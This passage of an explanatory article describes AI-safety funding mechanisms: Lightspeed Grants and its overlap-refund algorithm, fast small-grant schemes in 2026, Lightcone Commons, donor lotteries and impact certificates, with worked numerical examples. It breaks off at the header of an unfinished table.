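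Zach, a recommender in the round, also complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that policies meant to avoid funding a large share of advocacy projects had wasted evaluators' time, created uncertainty and put good grants at risk. These complaints don't show whether the blocked grants would have done harm, but they do show that vetting has drawbacks even when the reviewers are right, especially if they set the rules after people have applied.

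An advisory panel is a sensible compromise in principle. SFC gets nine opinions, but the most pessimistic organization can't block a grant, as it could if each member had a veto. But the organizations that know most about a proposal may also compete with the applicant for donors or disagree with the applicant's politics. SFC tells speculators and recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, and shows individual responses only to its own staff and the funders. This lets panel members speak freely, but makes it hard for an applicant to answer an unfair objection.

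SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes increasing chaos, because it thinks more grants would then carry serious risks. But a project that SFC refuses to handle could still get money through Lightcone Commons, where no participant can block another's grants. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz put money into both SFC and Lightcone Commons, so the funding could even come from the same two donors. Habryka said the blocked speculation grants finally prompted the decision to build Lightcone Commons.

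## Fast funding rounds, from Lightspeed Grants to Lightcone Commons

A slow decision hurts a small project more than a large one. An organization with reserves can keep working while a funder decides. A researcher who wants $15,000 to live on for three months needs another $15,000 to live on during a three-month wait, or has to take a job and perhaps drop the idea. People with savings can wait longer, but having savings has little to do with how good their projects are. Some opportunities also expire, such as a conference or a student's free summer.

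Not knowing when a funding decision will come makes the wait worse, because applicants who expect an answer on 1 August can plan around that date, even if it is two months away. Fast funding rounds try to shorten the wait and set a date for the decision.

### Lightspeed Grants

Oliver Habryka's organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened applications for Lightspeed Grants in June 2023, with Jaan Tallinn as the main funder. It planned to give away $5 million and invited requests for $5,000 to $5 million. Individuals could also apply, with Hack Club Bank as their fiscal sponsor if they needed one.

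Lightcone designed the application to take one or two hours. It expected some people to agonize over the form anyway, so it held weekly video calls where they could fill it in together. One prospective applicant doubted the estimate because the form asked people who would live on the grant to include their payroll taxes, which could take longer to work out than the rest of the application. Habryka said a rough idea was good enough.

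Most applicants would hear within 60 days, around the start of August. Those with an urgent need could apply for a venture grant and ask for an answer within 14 days. Speculators from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could each approve these grants alone, using their existing budgets, without waiting for the round to finish. As in SFF's own rounds, the evaluators would later adjust the speculators' budgets. Habryka was confident that Lightspeed could answer within two weeks, but warned that this might mean rejecting a lot of people.

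About five evaluators handled the main round. Lightcone and the funders chose them for their reasoning and because they knew many of the likely applicants and referees. None evaluated for SFF in the rounds just before or after, so anyone who applied to both had different evaluators each time.

### How the algorithm divided the money

Each evaluator drew a curve for each project showing how much good another dollar would do as the project's funding grew. The funders decided how much money each evaluator should distribute. An algorithm then worked out what each evaluator would fund alone and refunded them wherever their choices overlapped. If four evaluators each gave a project $1,000, for example, each got $750 back and the project received $1,000. Each evaluator's refund went to whatever they wanted to fund next, and the algorithm repeated these steps until the refunds were close to zero.

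Suppose two evaluators, Dana and Eli, have $100,000 each. Dana wants to give $60,000 to project X and the rest to Y. Eli wants to give $40,000 to X, then $50,000 to Z, and the rest to Y. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

| Step | Dana's choices | Eli's choices | New overlap | Refund to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X 60, Y 40 | X 40, Z 50, Y 10 | 40 on X, 10 on Y | 25 |
| 2 | X 60, Y 65 | X 40, Z 50, Y 35 | 25 on Y | 12.5 |
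| 3 | X 60, Y 77.5 | X 40, Z 50, Y 47.5 | 12.5 on Y | 6.25 |
| End | X 60, Y 90 | X 40, Z 50, Y 60 | None | 0 |

X receives $60,000, Y $90,000 and Z $50,000, which uses up the $200,000. Dana pays $40,000 of X's $60,000 and Eli pays the other $20,000. If the evaluators had sent their original lists, X would have received $100,000, far more than either wanted it to have.

The algorithm reduces the waiting game between funders but doesn't remove it. In this example, Eli would gain nothing by leaving X off the list, because both evaluators' last dollars go to Y anyway and the three totals would stay the same. But if Eli's spare money went to Z, which Dana doesn't want to fund, hiding an interest in X would move $20,000 from Y to Z. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, concedes that people can game this kind of system a little, but thinks it would be obvious. Zvi has helped allocate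 SFF's money four times, using the process that Lightspeed modelled its own on.

### What Lightspeed funded

The round received about 600 requests totaling roughly $150 million, or $350 million if every applicant received the maximum they had asked for. Habryka thought that $15 million to $20 million of this met the standard he had used at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and that he would probably have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. He expected the round to distribute $5 million to $10 million.

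Lightspeed Grants recommended $9.62 million, all of it from Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which published the grants alongside its own for the second half of the year. The list has 95 Lightspeed entries, so roughly one application in six succeeded. The median recommendation was about $55,000, and 42 were below $50,000. SFF's own concurrent process recommended a similar amount, $9.16 million, to only 34 recipients, so Lightspeed evidently funded smaller projects.

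The list ranges from established research groups to some odd one-person projects:

| Recipient | Recommended by Lightspeed |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $493,000 |
| FAR AI | $472,577 |
| Schnabel AI Safety Litigation | $404,200 |
| Palisade Research | $401,627 |
| Apollo Research | $277,169 |
| Van Nostrand Vegan Nutrition | $60,000 |
| Timaeus | $29,400 |
| PauseAI | $20,000 |
| Wiebe Replication Crisis | $16,800 |
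| Chaudhry AI-Bio Policy | $1,000 |

About $450,000 of the total was not new money, because four recipients had already received larger speculation grants that covered it. Apollo, Timaeus and the tooth-decay company Lantern Bioworks also received money from Manifund's regrantors, so the new evaluators were partly choosing from the same pool of projects. For 68 of the 95 entries, the list gives only a short title and leaves the purpose for a later Lightspeed announcement, which makes it hard to judge how the smaller grants turned out.

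The money came in two tranches. The first was about $5.7 million, close to the original plan. Then more funding arrived, and Habryka said that Lightspeed reversed some of its rejections. The second tranche added almost $4 million, and 27 recipients got money only from that one. They presumably include people whom Lightspeed had at first turned down for lack of money.

### Whether Lightspeed was fast

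Habryka later recalled that everyone who asked for a quick answer had one within two weeks, and that the main decisions went out on time or perhaps a week or two late. But on 29 July, 23 days after applications closed, Lightspeed emailed more than 200 people who had asked to be considered for both routes, telling them that the time for venture grants was over and that they should expect a final decision around 14 August and any money by the end of the month. Some of them may have had no answer about a venture grant until that email. One applicant heard nothing for months because the email with the decision had bounced.

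A decision on 14 August would have come 39 days after the deadline, or about ten weeks after applications opened. That is quick for a round with 600 applications, but the LTFF's median response time had recently been 29 days. The LTFF also accepted 37% of its applications, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. Its typical applicant therefore heard back sooner and was more than twice as likely to be accepted as a Lightspeed applicant. Lightspeed's advantage was that applicants knew roughly when they would hear back, whereas a minority of LTFF applicants waited far longer than the median. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly thought that Lightspeed had taken longer than planned but had handled the delay much better than the LTFF did.

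The same commenter found it strange that a fast scheme used an algorithm that can't start until every evaluator has finished. Habryka replied that the speed came from the speculators, and that he knew of no faster way to get a grant than asking one of them. By that account, the fast part of Lightspeed was essentially regranting, in which one person with a budget approves the grant.

### Why no second round followed

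Lightspeed paid its five evaluators $20,000 each. It also took about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it Habryka's. He thought his time was worth about $700,000 a year to the organization, although he drew no salary. He estimated he would need about $500,000 a year to run more rounds. With one round a year of the same size, that would have been about 5% of the money Lightspeed gave out.

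Nobody offered to pay this. Open Philanthropy told Lightcone it would fund only the work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. FTX's bankruptcy estate was also suing Lightcone, and Habryka said the lawsuit didn't combine well with distributing millions of dollars. He was interested in trying again but didn't know whether it could be sustainable.

Lightspeed closed even though it had far more good applications than it could fund and a donor willing to give more than planned. Donors are often less willing to pay for the work of choosing grants than for the grants themselves, and a fast round needs a lot of that work in a short time.

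### Fast small grants in 2026

Several faster and smaller schemes appeared in 2026. One of them, grantmaking.ai, ran a $1 million grant round to build up a public database of AI safety projects that need money. Anton Makiievskyi funded the round, and Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch reviewed the applications. Projects could ask for $5,000 to $50,000. The organizers guaranteed a priority review to anyone who applied by 13 July and aimed to make all decisions by 28 July. Most of each application was public, and the organizers set aside $100,000 for the most helpful commenters to give out as grants.

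The round closed in July, as planned, after funding 33 of its 581 applications. Its acceptance rate of under 6% was about a third of Lightspeed's. According to Manifund, which handled the payments, the organizers screened out 143 applications and the reviewers endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have taken about $1.8 million more.

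Quick decisions don't help applicants much when so few of them get funded. Lightspeed gave out about $16,000 per application received, and grantmaking.ai about $1,700. If each application to grantmaking.ai took two hours, applicants spent a combined total of about 35 hours per funded project. Some of this work remained useful, because other donors can still find the proposals in the database, and Lightcone Commons later imported them.

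The organizers had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In their retrospective on 14 August, they mentioned "many ideas for the future" but said the plans would take time. They had not announced a second round by November.

Leo Gao's $10,000 microgrants have almost no process. Gao, an alignment researcher, asked Manifund for help with the logistics, sent over a document describing the scheme and launched it the same day. Gao wants ambitious, unusual ideas that would be "big if true" and that other funders might hesitate to support, and dislikes academic grant-speak and incremental papers. By July 2026 Gao had made ten grants, mostly for technical AI safety work. Manifund treated the scheme as a pilot for regrantors who put up some of their own money. A small programme needs little organization when one person chooses the grants and someone else handles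 the payments, but this one depends entirely on Gao's taste and spare time.

BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants are the largest of these schemes by number of grants, and the only one run by an organization's own staff. They started as a perk for people taking BlueDot's project course, who needed to rent computing power or pay for access to AI models. BlueDot told participants in *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* that most applications would take under 15 minutes. The first 77 grants came to just over $50,000, or about $650 each, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Most paid for computing power or access to AI models, but BlueDot thought some of the others were among its best grants, and expanded the programme.

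It now accepts applications from well beyond its courses. The 1,181 grants average about $3,000, and in the second half of October BlueDot was making about six a day. In September Coefficient Giving handed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot. BlueDot's own grants for these career moves go up to $200,000 and take 12 days on average, slower than a Rapid Grant but much faster than the three months Coefficient Giving allows for its remaining open calls.

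| Scheme | Who decides | Size of grants | Time from application to decision | Number funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai | Three reviewers | $5,000 to $50,000 | About two weeks from the priority deadline (planned) | 33 of 581 |
| Leo Gao's microgrants | Gao | $10,000 | No fixed time | 10 by July 2026 |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | BlueDot's staff | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | 1,181 by November 2026 |
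| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | BlueDot's staff | Up to $200,000 | 12 days on average | 95 by November 2026 |

BlueDot can decide quickly partly because its Rapid Grants are small, so a mistake loses little money, and partly because it had already taught or worked with many of the first recipients. Coefficient Giving, which supports BlueDot, has in effect sped up small grants by delegating them to an organization closer to the applicants. This is similar to a donor choosing a regrantor, except that BlueDot has employees to share the work.

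### Lightcone Commons

Habryka returned to funding rounds in July 2026 with Lightcone Commons. It keeps the core of Lightspeed's method, but lets any number of funders join and charges fees to cover its costs.

Funders and evaluators each draw up a funding order, a list of where they would send each successive dollar. Evaluators list projects, and funders can list evaluators as well. For example, a funder might give money through one evaluator until the first evaluator's next recommendation looks no better than a second evaluator's, then divide further money between the two. Funders can bring their own evaluators, and nobody has to commit any money until the end.

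Lightspeed's algorithm divided overlapping grants equally, but participants in Lightcone Commons split them in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has a budget of $9 million and another has $1 million. Both want to support the same project, the first with up to $100,000 and the second with up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $90,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller one pays the other $10,000 plus the remaining $50,000. Under an equal split, the smaller funder would have paid $100,000 in total instead of $60,000.

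The time a funder needs to spend depends on how much they delegate. *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's launch post, suggests two or three hours for someone who brings a trusted evaluator, about ten for someone who has to choose among unfamiliar ones, and 50 for someone who wants to pick projects directly. Once every funder has approved the final list, each has two months to pay. Lightcone bars any funder who misses that deadline from all later rounds.

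Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to start with and another 20 to 30 for each round. They can ignore subjects they don't know, which SFF's recommenders can't fully do. In SFF's 2026 round, the recommenders had to familiarize themselves with more than 200 applications in what was supposed to be 30 hours of work. Zvi has consistently spent more than that on SFF's rounds, sometimes several times more, but still felt short of time and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Letting evaluators specialize should help, though an unusual project might then fall outside everyone's specialty.

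By November the platform had confirmed fifteen evaluators, including Habryka, Zvi, Scott Alexander and Richard Ngo, all four of whom had already helped direct AI safety money elsewhere. Habryka selects all the evaluators except those funders bring, so he has considerable influence over a system he describes as neutral.

Applying is easier than at SFF. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* asks applicants what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and a few logistical questions. They can edit their answers after submitting. By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform can read the application.

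Participants can't veto each other's grants, which creates risks. Lightcone can decline to pay out a grant through its own charity or company, but the funder can still send the money another way.

### What Lightcone Commons charges

Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, with discounts for the largest. The platform keeps 3%, and 2% goes to the evaluators who recommended the grants. The 5% fee is about the share of its grants that Lightspeed would have needed to continue. Full fees on $45 million would be $1.35 million for the platform and $900,000 for evaluators. The real figures will be lower, because of the discounts and because Lightcone waived its fees on the roughly $2.8 million that the LTFF is spending as it closes.

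The fees deal with the problem that ended Lightspeed, as long as the rounds stay large. A commenter on Zvi's post still found it odd to rely on an organization that often seems close to running out of money. Lightcone's income from the platform will depend on how much funders give, and funders can leave at any time.

Paying evaluators a percentage, rather than Lightspeed's flat $20,000, also rewards them for persuading funders, whether or not the grants turn out well. Fifteen evaluators sharing $900,000 would receive an average of $60,000 each, and those whom funders trust most would earn much more. The Future Fund's payments to regrantors raised a similar worry about incentives. Funders can drop an evaluator who disappoints them, but with monthly or quarterly rounds they will often have to decide before they know how earlier grants went.

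### Direct grantors

Funders can give individuals budgets to make immediate grants to projects that can't wait for a round. These direct grantors do the same job as Lightspeed's venture grantors and SFF's speculators. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget.

If the round allocates $40,000, the project gets the other $30,000 and the grantor can spend the original $10,000 again. If it allocates $6,000, the project gets nothing more and the grantor recovers $6,000. If it allocates nothing, the grantor's budget shrinks by $10,000, though the funder can choose to restore part of it when a project narrowly misses funding. The project keeps the original $10,000 in every case, so it can start work without depending on the round's outcome.

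Repayment lets a grantor give out more than their starting budget. A grantor who starts with $100,000 and gets back 80% of each round's spending could make about $295,000 of grants in a year with four rounds, and about $466,000 in a year with twelve. SFF's speculators began with $4 million between them and now have about $20 million.

It also pushes grantors towards projects that the round's evaluators are likely to approve. A grantor who backs a project only they appreciate will usually lose the money, even if the project later succeeds. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to give more to grantors whose past grants look valuable, which could offset this, but the next round's evaluators are still the main judges. The system therefore works best for funding projects early when most evaluators will like them, and less well for the neglected projects that regranting is supposed to find.

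SFF largely requires applicants to win a speculation grant before it evaluates them on equal terms with everyone else. Habryka dropped this condition for Lightcone Commons, where applicants can get money sooner through a direct grant but don't need one to enter the round.

### The first round

At the launch, funders had tentatively offered about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Habryka expected to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. By mid-October one of the evaluators was predicting about $50 million, and by November the platform's forecast was about $45 million, nearly five times what Lightspeed gave out.

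Lightcone Commons announced in November that it had decided the round's grants. One is $275,000 for Manifold Markets, the prediction site that Manifund grew out of. In 2023 Habryka had listed an earlier $200,000 grant to Manifold as an example of what Lightspeed wanted to fund, so he already favoured at least one of the recipients.

The first round was not especially fast. Applications closed on 23 August, recommendations were due two months later, and payment could take up to another month. Lightspeed had planned to answer applicants about four weeks after its deadline. Direct grants were limited in this round, but in future Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within a week or two of applying.

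The second round closes in mid-December. Habryka hopes to hold monthly rounds starting in early 2027 and to cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Lightspeed promised about the same wait, but only to applicants who said their need was urgent.

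## Donor lotteries: one donor, chosen by chance, directs the whole pool

In regranting and in funding rounds, someone chooses who decides where the money goes. A donor picks the regrantor, and Habryka picks most of Lightcone Commons' evaluators. A donor lottery leaves that choice to chance, with odds proportional to each donor's contribution to the pool.

Suppose twenty donors put in $5,000 each. Each has a 5% chance of directing the whole $100,000 and a 95% chance of directing nothing, so the expected amount each directs is still $5,000. On average, donors also don't lose money to causes the others prefer. Each has a 95% chance that someone else will direct their $5,000, an expected loss of $4,750, and a 5% chance of directing the other nineteen donors' $95,000, an expected gain of $4,750.

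The gain comes mainly from research. Say 100 hours of investigation would make a gift do 30% more good, and the donor values an hour at $50. For a $5,000 gift, the research costs $5,000 of time and adds the equivalent of $1,500, so it isn't worth doing. For the $100,000 pool, the same research adds $30,000. The net gain is $25,000, and a 5% chance of that is worth $1,250 to each entrant, a quarter of the original gift. Only the winner of the twenty entrants does the research, so the average is five hours per entrant.

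A winner can also do things that a $5,000 donor can't, such as pay someone's salary for a year. Charities will spend longer answering questions from a person with $100,000 to give.

### When pooling helps

The arithmetic assumes that, research aside, a dollar does about as much good in a large gift as in a small one. This is often untrue for small organizations. A charity with a budget of $50,000 would probably prefer a certain $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000. The winner can split the pool among several projects, but then has to find several good ones. A donor who already knows of a promising small project that others have overlooked should therefore fund it directly. Carl Shulman, who proposed donor lotteries, suggested that small donors use them to reach $50,000 to $500,000. He thought that winners of pools in the millions might miss small opportunities.

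The winner also has to research where to give. Deere and Vollmer (2020), in *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season*, argue that extra thinking is more likely to improve a decision than to make it worse. If the winner skips the research and sends the $100,000 to the charity that would have received the $5,000, the charity gets the same amount on average, and the entrants have wasted only the effort of holding a lottery. The worst case is a careless winner who gives the whole pool to a group that can use only a fraction of it.

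### The lotteries from 2017 to 2025

Shulman set out the idea in *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (March 2016). Donors could already turn a small gift into a small chance of a large one by gambling or buying risky investments, but the costs of arranging this put individuals off. One donor with a donor-advised fund could arrange such gambles cheaply for many others. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed to try it with his own fund.

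Under the original plan, $1,000 would buy a 1% chance of directing $99,000. Christiano would cover any shortfall in contributions and keep a 1% fee for taking that risk. By January 2017, 18 people had contributed $45,650. As he explained in *Donor lottery details*, he reduced the prize to that amount, so that one of them was certain to win, and dropped the fee because he no longer bore any risk. Organizing the lottery had taken him three or four hours.

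Christiano gave each entrant a range of numbers, out of about 1.1 trillion, sized in proportion to their contribution. The winning number came from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) beacon that publishes random numbers every minute. He also posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the terms beforehand, which would expose any later change. On 15 January the beacon produced 55,689,239,567, a number in the range of Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had contributed $5,050.

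The Centre for Effective Altruism took over the next lottery, and its EA Funds project ran several more. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, took over in 2022. Its *Donor Lottery* is the source for the pool sizes of the lotteries after the first.

| Draw | Pools |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | $45,650 |
| January 2018 | $100,000 |
| January 2019 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
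| January 2020 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2021 | $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2022 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
| January 2023 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
| January 2024 | $100,000 |
| January 2025 | $200,000 |

These later lotteries had fixed pools, so an entrant's odds didn't depend on how many other people took part. This required a guarantor, who in effect held all the unsold tickets, as a reply under *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* explains. In the January 2025 draw, 21 donors contributed $108,578 towards a pool of $200,000, so together they had a 54% chance of winning and the guarantor had 46%. If a donor won, the guarantor had to add about $91,400. If the guarantor won, it would direct the donors' $108,578. On average the guarantor neither gains nor loses, but it needs to be able to afford a loss. An anonymous donor won the draw.

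The 16 pools from 2018 onwards total $7.42 million, but Giving What We Can puts the winnings at $4.7 million. Presumably the guarantor won the rest, as happened with the $100,000 pool in January 2019. Two entrants won a total of $2.5 million in January 2022, more than half of all the winnings.

Relying on outside institutions caused some trouble. A US government shutdown took the NIST beacon offline before the January 2019 draw. *Announcing an updated drawing protocol* proposed using earthquake data instead, but the organizers returned to the beacon four days later. Losing a guarantor mattered more. According to a reply under *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, the largest pool fell from $2 million to $100,000 after the previous backer withdrew, for reasons the organizers said were unrelated to the lottery.

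The draw in January 2025 seems to have been the last. That April, Giving What We Can announced in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) that it was dropping the lottery to concentrate on its pledge. It was in early talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about them taking it over, and offered to share its code. Someone who asked in December 2025 whether there would be a lottery that year was told that Giving What We Can wouldn't run one but that people could perhaps organize their own. There is no sign that anyone did in 2025 or 2026.

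### What the winners did with the money

Without the lottery, Telleen-Lawton would have spent a couple of hours choosing among familiar organizations. But with $45,650 to give, Telleen-Lawton no longer thought it was good enough to fund well-known groups that larger funders already supported, and took more than three years to find something better.

Telleen-Lawton found the first opportunity through work, while teaching at two workshops near Prague in October 2017, and was impressed by how well the Czech Association for Effective Altruism had organized them. In a comment under *Donor lottery details*, Telleen-Lawton explained that the association had recently lost its director, who had run it nearly full time for very little pay. A $25,000 grant let it employ someone, which Telleen-Lawton believes would otherwise have taken at least eight more months. AI safety benefited indirectly, because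 the association went on to help organize a summer school on AI alignment and an AI safety research programme.

The other $23,500 went to Epidemic Forecasting, which a friend mentioned to Telleen-Lawton in April 2020. The project combined disease models with forecasters' judgement to advise governments on Covid-19. It needed to know quickly how many people it could hire, and Telleen-Lawton thought that funders with fixed grant cycles might have been too slow.

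Neither group had known that Telleen-Lawton had money to give. Telleen-Lawton thought that not advertising this was probably the biggest mistake. Another was failing to invest the money properly before giving it away, which cost at least $5,000.

Adam Gleave, who later became a Manifund regrantor, won the right to direct $100,000 in January 2018. He published his *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) that November, mainly for other donors, because several of the organizations he had chosen still needed money. One recipient was ALLFED, a young group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Gleave reviewed it from scratch, which would make little sense for a $5,000 gift.

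Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, won the right to direct $500,000 in January 2019 and expected to spend it on the far future or on building up effective altruism. According to *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (2020), the far-future field had plenty of large donors who knew it better, and effective altruist organizations were hard to judge from Hong Kong without knowing the people in San Francisco and London. Rheingans-Yoo instead gave $165,000 to the European and Asian branches of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to farmed meat, and then turned to Covid-19. Almost two years after the draw, Rheingans-Yoo was still inviting proposals for a third phase (*2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2*, 2020).

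EA Forum's overview *Donor lotteries* includes detailed reports from only these three winners. Together they directed about $646,000, roughly a seventh of all the money won. They may well have been more diligent than the winners who published nothing. A fourth winner, Patrick Brinich-Langlois, asked the forum in July 2021 what to do with half a million dollars and received 52 comments.

Winners don't have to explain their decisions. *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* (2018) considers whether expecting winners to write reports discourages people from entering. Its author first concluded that reports probably did more good than harm, because other donors could use the research, but became unsure after someone pointed out that readers might overrate a winner's judgement.

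### Whether a winner can do better than an expert fund

A small donor who has no time for research can give to a fund whose managers do it for a living. An anonymous critic argued in *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* (2025) that lotteries wrongly assume anyone can evaluate grants well. In the discussion that followed, the critic said it would be surprising, and would reflect badly on EA Funds, if a randomly chosen effective altruist could efficiently find better grants than one of its managers.

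But the winner can still give the pool to a fund. Suppose the winner of $100,000 spends $5,000 worth of time looking for something 50% better than the fund's grants, and gives to the fund if nothing turns up. Success would add the equivalent of $50,000, so the search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10%. This calculation assumes that the winner can tell whether the search has succeeded. A winner who mistakes a worse option for a better one will choose it over the fund.

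Winners may also not research where to give. In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022), Kaufman writes of once donating enough to justify serious research, but doing little of it and giving to the same places as a much smaller donor would have. Kaufman also thought the case for lotteries had been stronger in 2016, when far fewer people worked full time on allocating effective altruist money.

The winners' reports suggest that contacts matter at least as much as time. Telleen-Lawton found both projects through work and friends, and came to believe there was room for donors giving five- or six-figure sums, though perhaps only for those well placed to hear of opportunities. Rheingans-Yoo had more than ten times as much money but lacked those contacts, and considered deferring to the LTFF or its sister fund but found their grants just as hard to assess. An entrant with good contacts and some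 spare time has a decent case for buying a lottery ticket, but one without them would probably do better to pick a fund.

### Poor judgement and bad luck

A random draw could hand the money to someone with poor judgement, but it doesn't increase such people's influence on average. A donor who supplies 5% of the money would direct 5% of it without a lottery, and has a 5% chance of directing all of it with one. Also, at least six of the first 18 entrants worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, so the draw isn't from the general public.

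However, the average doesn't show that a large sum lets a donor do things a small one doesn't. Twenty careless donors with $5,000 each will mostly support existing charities, whereas one with $100,000 could start a harmful project. A lottery could therefore do damage if some entrants would back harmful work and a larger sum would make them more effective at it. A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* distinguished the entrant's interest from everyone else's, and wasn't convinced that one winner, even with more time to think, would allocate the money better than many donors acting separately.

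Some people accept the arithmetic but still dislike the result. One potential entrant expected to feel regret if the winner wasn't thoughtful. The odds may also seem unfair, since they favour the rich. Entries in the $100,000 lottery of January 2019 ranged from about $10 to more than $9,000, according to Giving What We Can, so some entrants had over 900 times the chance of others. But the larger donors would have had the same advantage if everyone had given directly. The organizers recommended that donors who want to see their own choices carried out, or to practise choosing, give part of their money directly and enter the lottery with the rest.

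### One decision in place of many

A donor lottery decentralizes the choice of who allocates the money. No foundation or wealthy donor has to judge who deserves a budget, as someone must in regranting, and an unknown person with $500 can win. But it concentrates the funding decision, because the winner's judgement replaces that of everyone else in the pool.

A donor lottery weakens the unilateralist's curse, because a harmful project has to appeal to the winner rather than to any one of twenty donors. Good projects lose those extra chances too, but the winner's $100,000 can launch a project that a single $5,000 gift could not. Telleen-Lawton preferred projects with little risk of harm, and thought that riskier ones should go to funders with several reviewers and a proper vetting process.

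## Impact certificates and retroactive funding: how they are meant to work

Regrantors, evaluators and lottery winners have to predict which projects will do well. A retroactive funder, also called the final buyer, can see a project's results before paying for it.

The best-known version comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Optimism, an organization that builds on Ethereum. They wanted to reward work that many people benefit from but few pay for, such as free software. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, a review by analysts who worked with Optimism, quotes Buterin's core principle that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". Optimism's *How Retro Funding Works* adds the slogan "impact=profit", meaning that people should profit in proportion to the good they do for the network.

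*Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (Buterin, 2021) explains that retroactive funding aims to change the incentives of people who are deciding what to do next. It can't change the work it pays for, because that work is already finished. For the incentive to work, people have to believe that a funder will pay for good results, and they need money to live on until they are paid.

An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project's good effects, which a retroactive funder may later buy. In an impact market, investors fund projects in return for certificates that they hope to sell.

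### What the owner of a certificate owns

Paul Christiano proposed certificates of impact in 2014. Under his rules, anyone who does something good can declare that they own the certificate for it, for instance at the end of a blog post. They can then keep, divide or sell it. Buyers should accept a certificate only if it comes from the people who did the work and no other certificate covers the same work. Each buyer decides what a certificate is worth, so one donor might pay $100,000 for one that another considers worthless.

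According to the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact*, the new holder of a certificate can claim credit for the project's impact after a sale, and the organization that did the work must acknowledge the sale. The seller can still say who did the work, but can no longer count its effects as their own contribution. Christiano expected funders to buy certificates mainly to do good, and didn't expect buyers to gain as much prestige as the people who did the work. A basic certificate gives its owner no control over the project and no share of its income.

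### Why buying should count like doing

Christiano asked users of the system to value a certificate as much as they would value causing the impact themselves. A funder who would pay $100,000 to get a tool built should pay the same for the certificate of an equally good tool that already exists. This sounds odd because buying the certificate doesn't produce another tool.

Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Losing a certificate*, treat selling a certificate as equivalent to undoing the work behind it. Suppose Ana finishes a project, sells its certificate to Ben for $10,000 and spends the money on a second, equally valuable project. Ben then counts the first project as his and Ana counts only the second. If Ana still counted the first project too, they would claim three projects in total when only two exist. Ana should therefore sell only if the money will do at least as much good as the work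 she is giving up credit for.

The rule can also reverse the waiting game between funders. In the earlier example, if Alice pays for project X alone, she gets 10 and Bob gets 16, because he can still spend his $100,000 on a second choice worth 6. The result changes if Alice receives the certificate for X and both count only the projects whose certificates they hold. Half of X is then worth 5 to each of them, the same as $83,000 spent on their second choice, so $83,000 is the most Bob would pay for half of the certificate and the least Alice would accept. If they trade at that price and spend the rest of their money on their second choices, Alice gets 15 by the original measure and Bob gets 11, so each would rather pay first. But if Bob doesn't follow the rule and values X no matter who owns the certificate, he can refuse to buy and still get 16.

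A funder who follows the rule will sometimes pay for work that would have happened anyway. Christiano's example was particle physicists who would have had to go out of their way to avoid doing some cosmology, so buying their certificates would have no counterfactual impact. He guessed that people leave many easy opportunities unused, and that getting them to act on these matters more than avoiding the occasional windfall.

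### One project from start to finish

Suppose a founder needs $20,000 to build a free tool that tests AI models for hidden flaws. The founder issues a certificate for the tool and sells 40% of it to an investor for $20,000, which values the whole certificate at $50,000. The founder then uses the money to build the tool.

Two years later, many researchers use the tool, and a retroactive funder buys the whole certificate for $100,000. The investor receives $40,000, twice what they paid. The founder receives $60,000, and the retroactive funder owns all the credit. If the tool had failed, nobody would have bought the certificate, the investor would have lost $20,000, and the founder would have owed nothing. An investor who never sells, because no buyer appears or because they want to keep the credit, is in much the same position as an ordinary donor.

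The sale protects the founder from a loss. If the tool has a 50% chance of success, a founder who pays the $20,000 personally ends up either $80,000 ahead or $20,000 behind. A founder who sells the 40% stake ends up $60,000 ahead or breaks even. The average gain is $30,000 either way.

Buterin shows why this protection matters with the example of a young developer who has a 50% chance of a retroactive reward and a 30% chance of succeeding in some other way. If the two are independent, the developer has a 35% chance of getting neither. If funders favour people who haven't already succeeded, this falls to 20%. An investor with small stakes in many projects needs this protection less, because wins and losses partly cancel out. Buterin concludes that funders should give a little weight to need but judge projects mainly by their effects.

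### What an investor would pay

An investor who cares only about the average return will pay up to

share × final price × p × q ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

where p is the project's chance of success, q is the chance that a buyer then appears and pays the expected price, r is the annual return the investor could earn elsewhere, and t is the wait in years. The table applies this to the 40% stake, assuming a final price of $100,000.

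| Chance of success | Immediate, certain buyer | Two-year wait, 10% annual return | Same wait, 80% chance of a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
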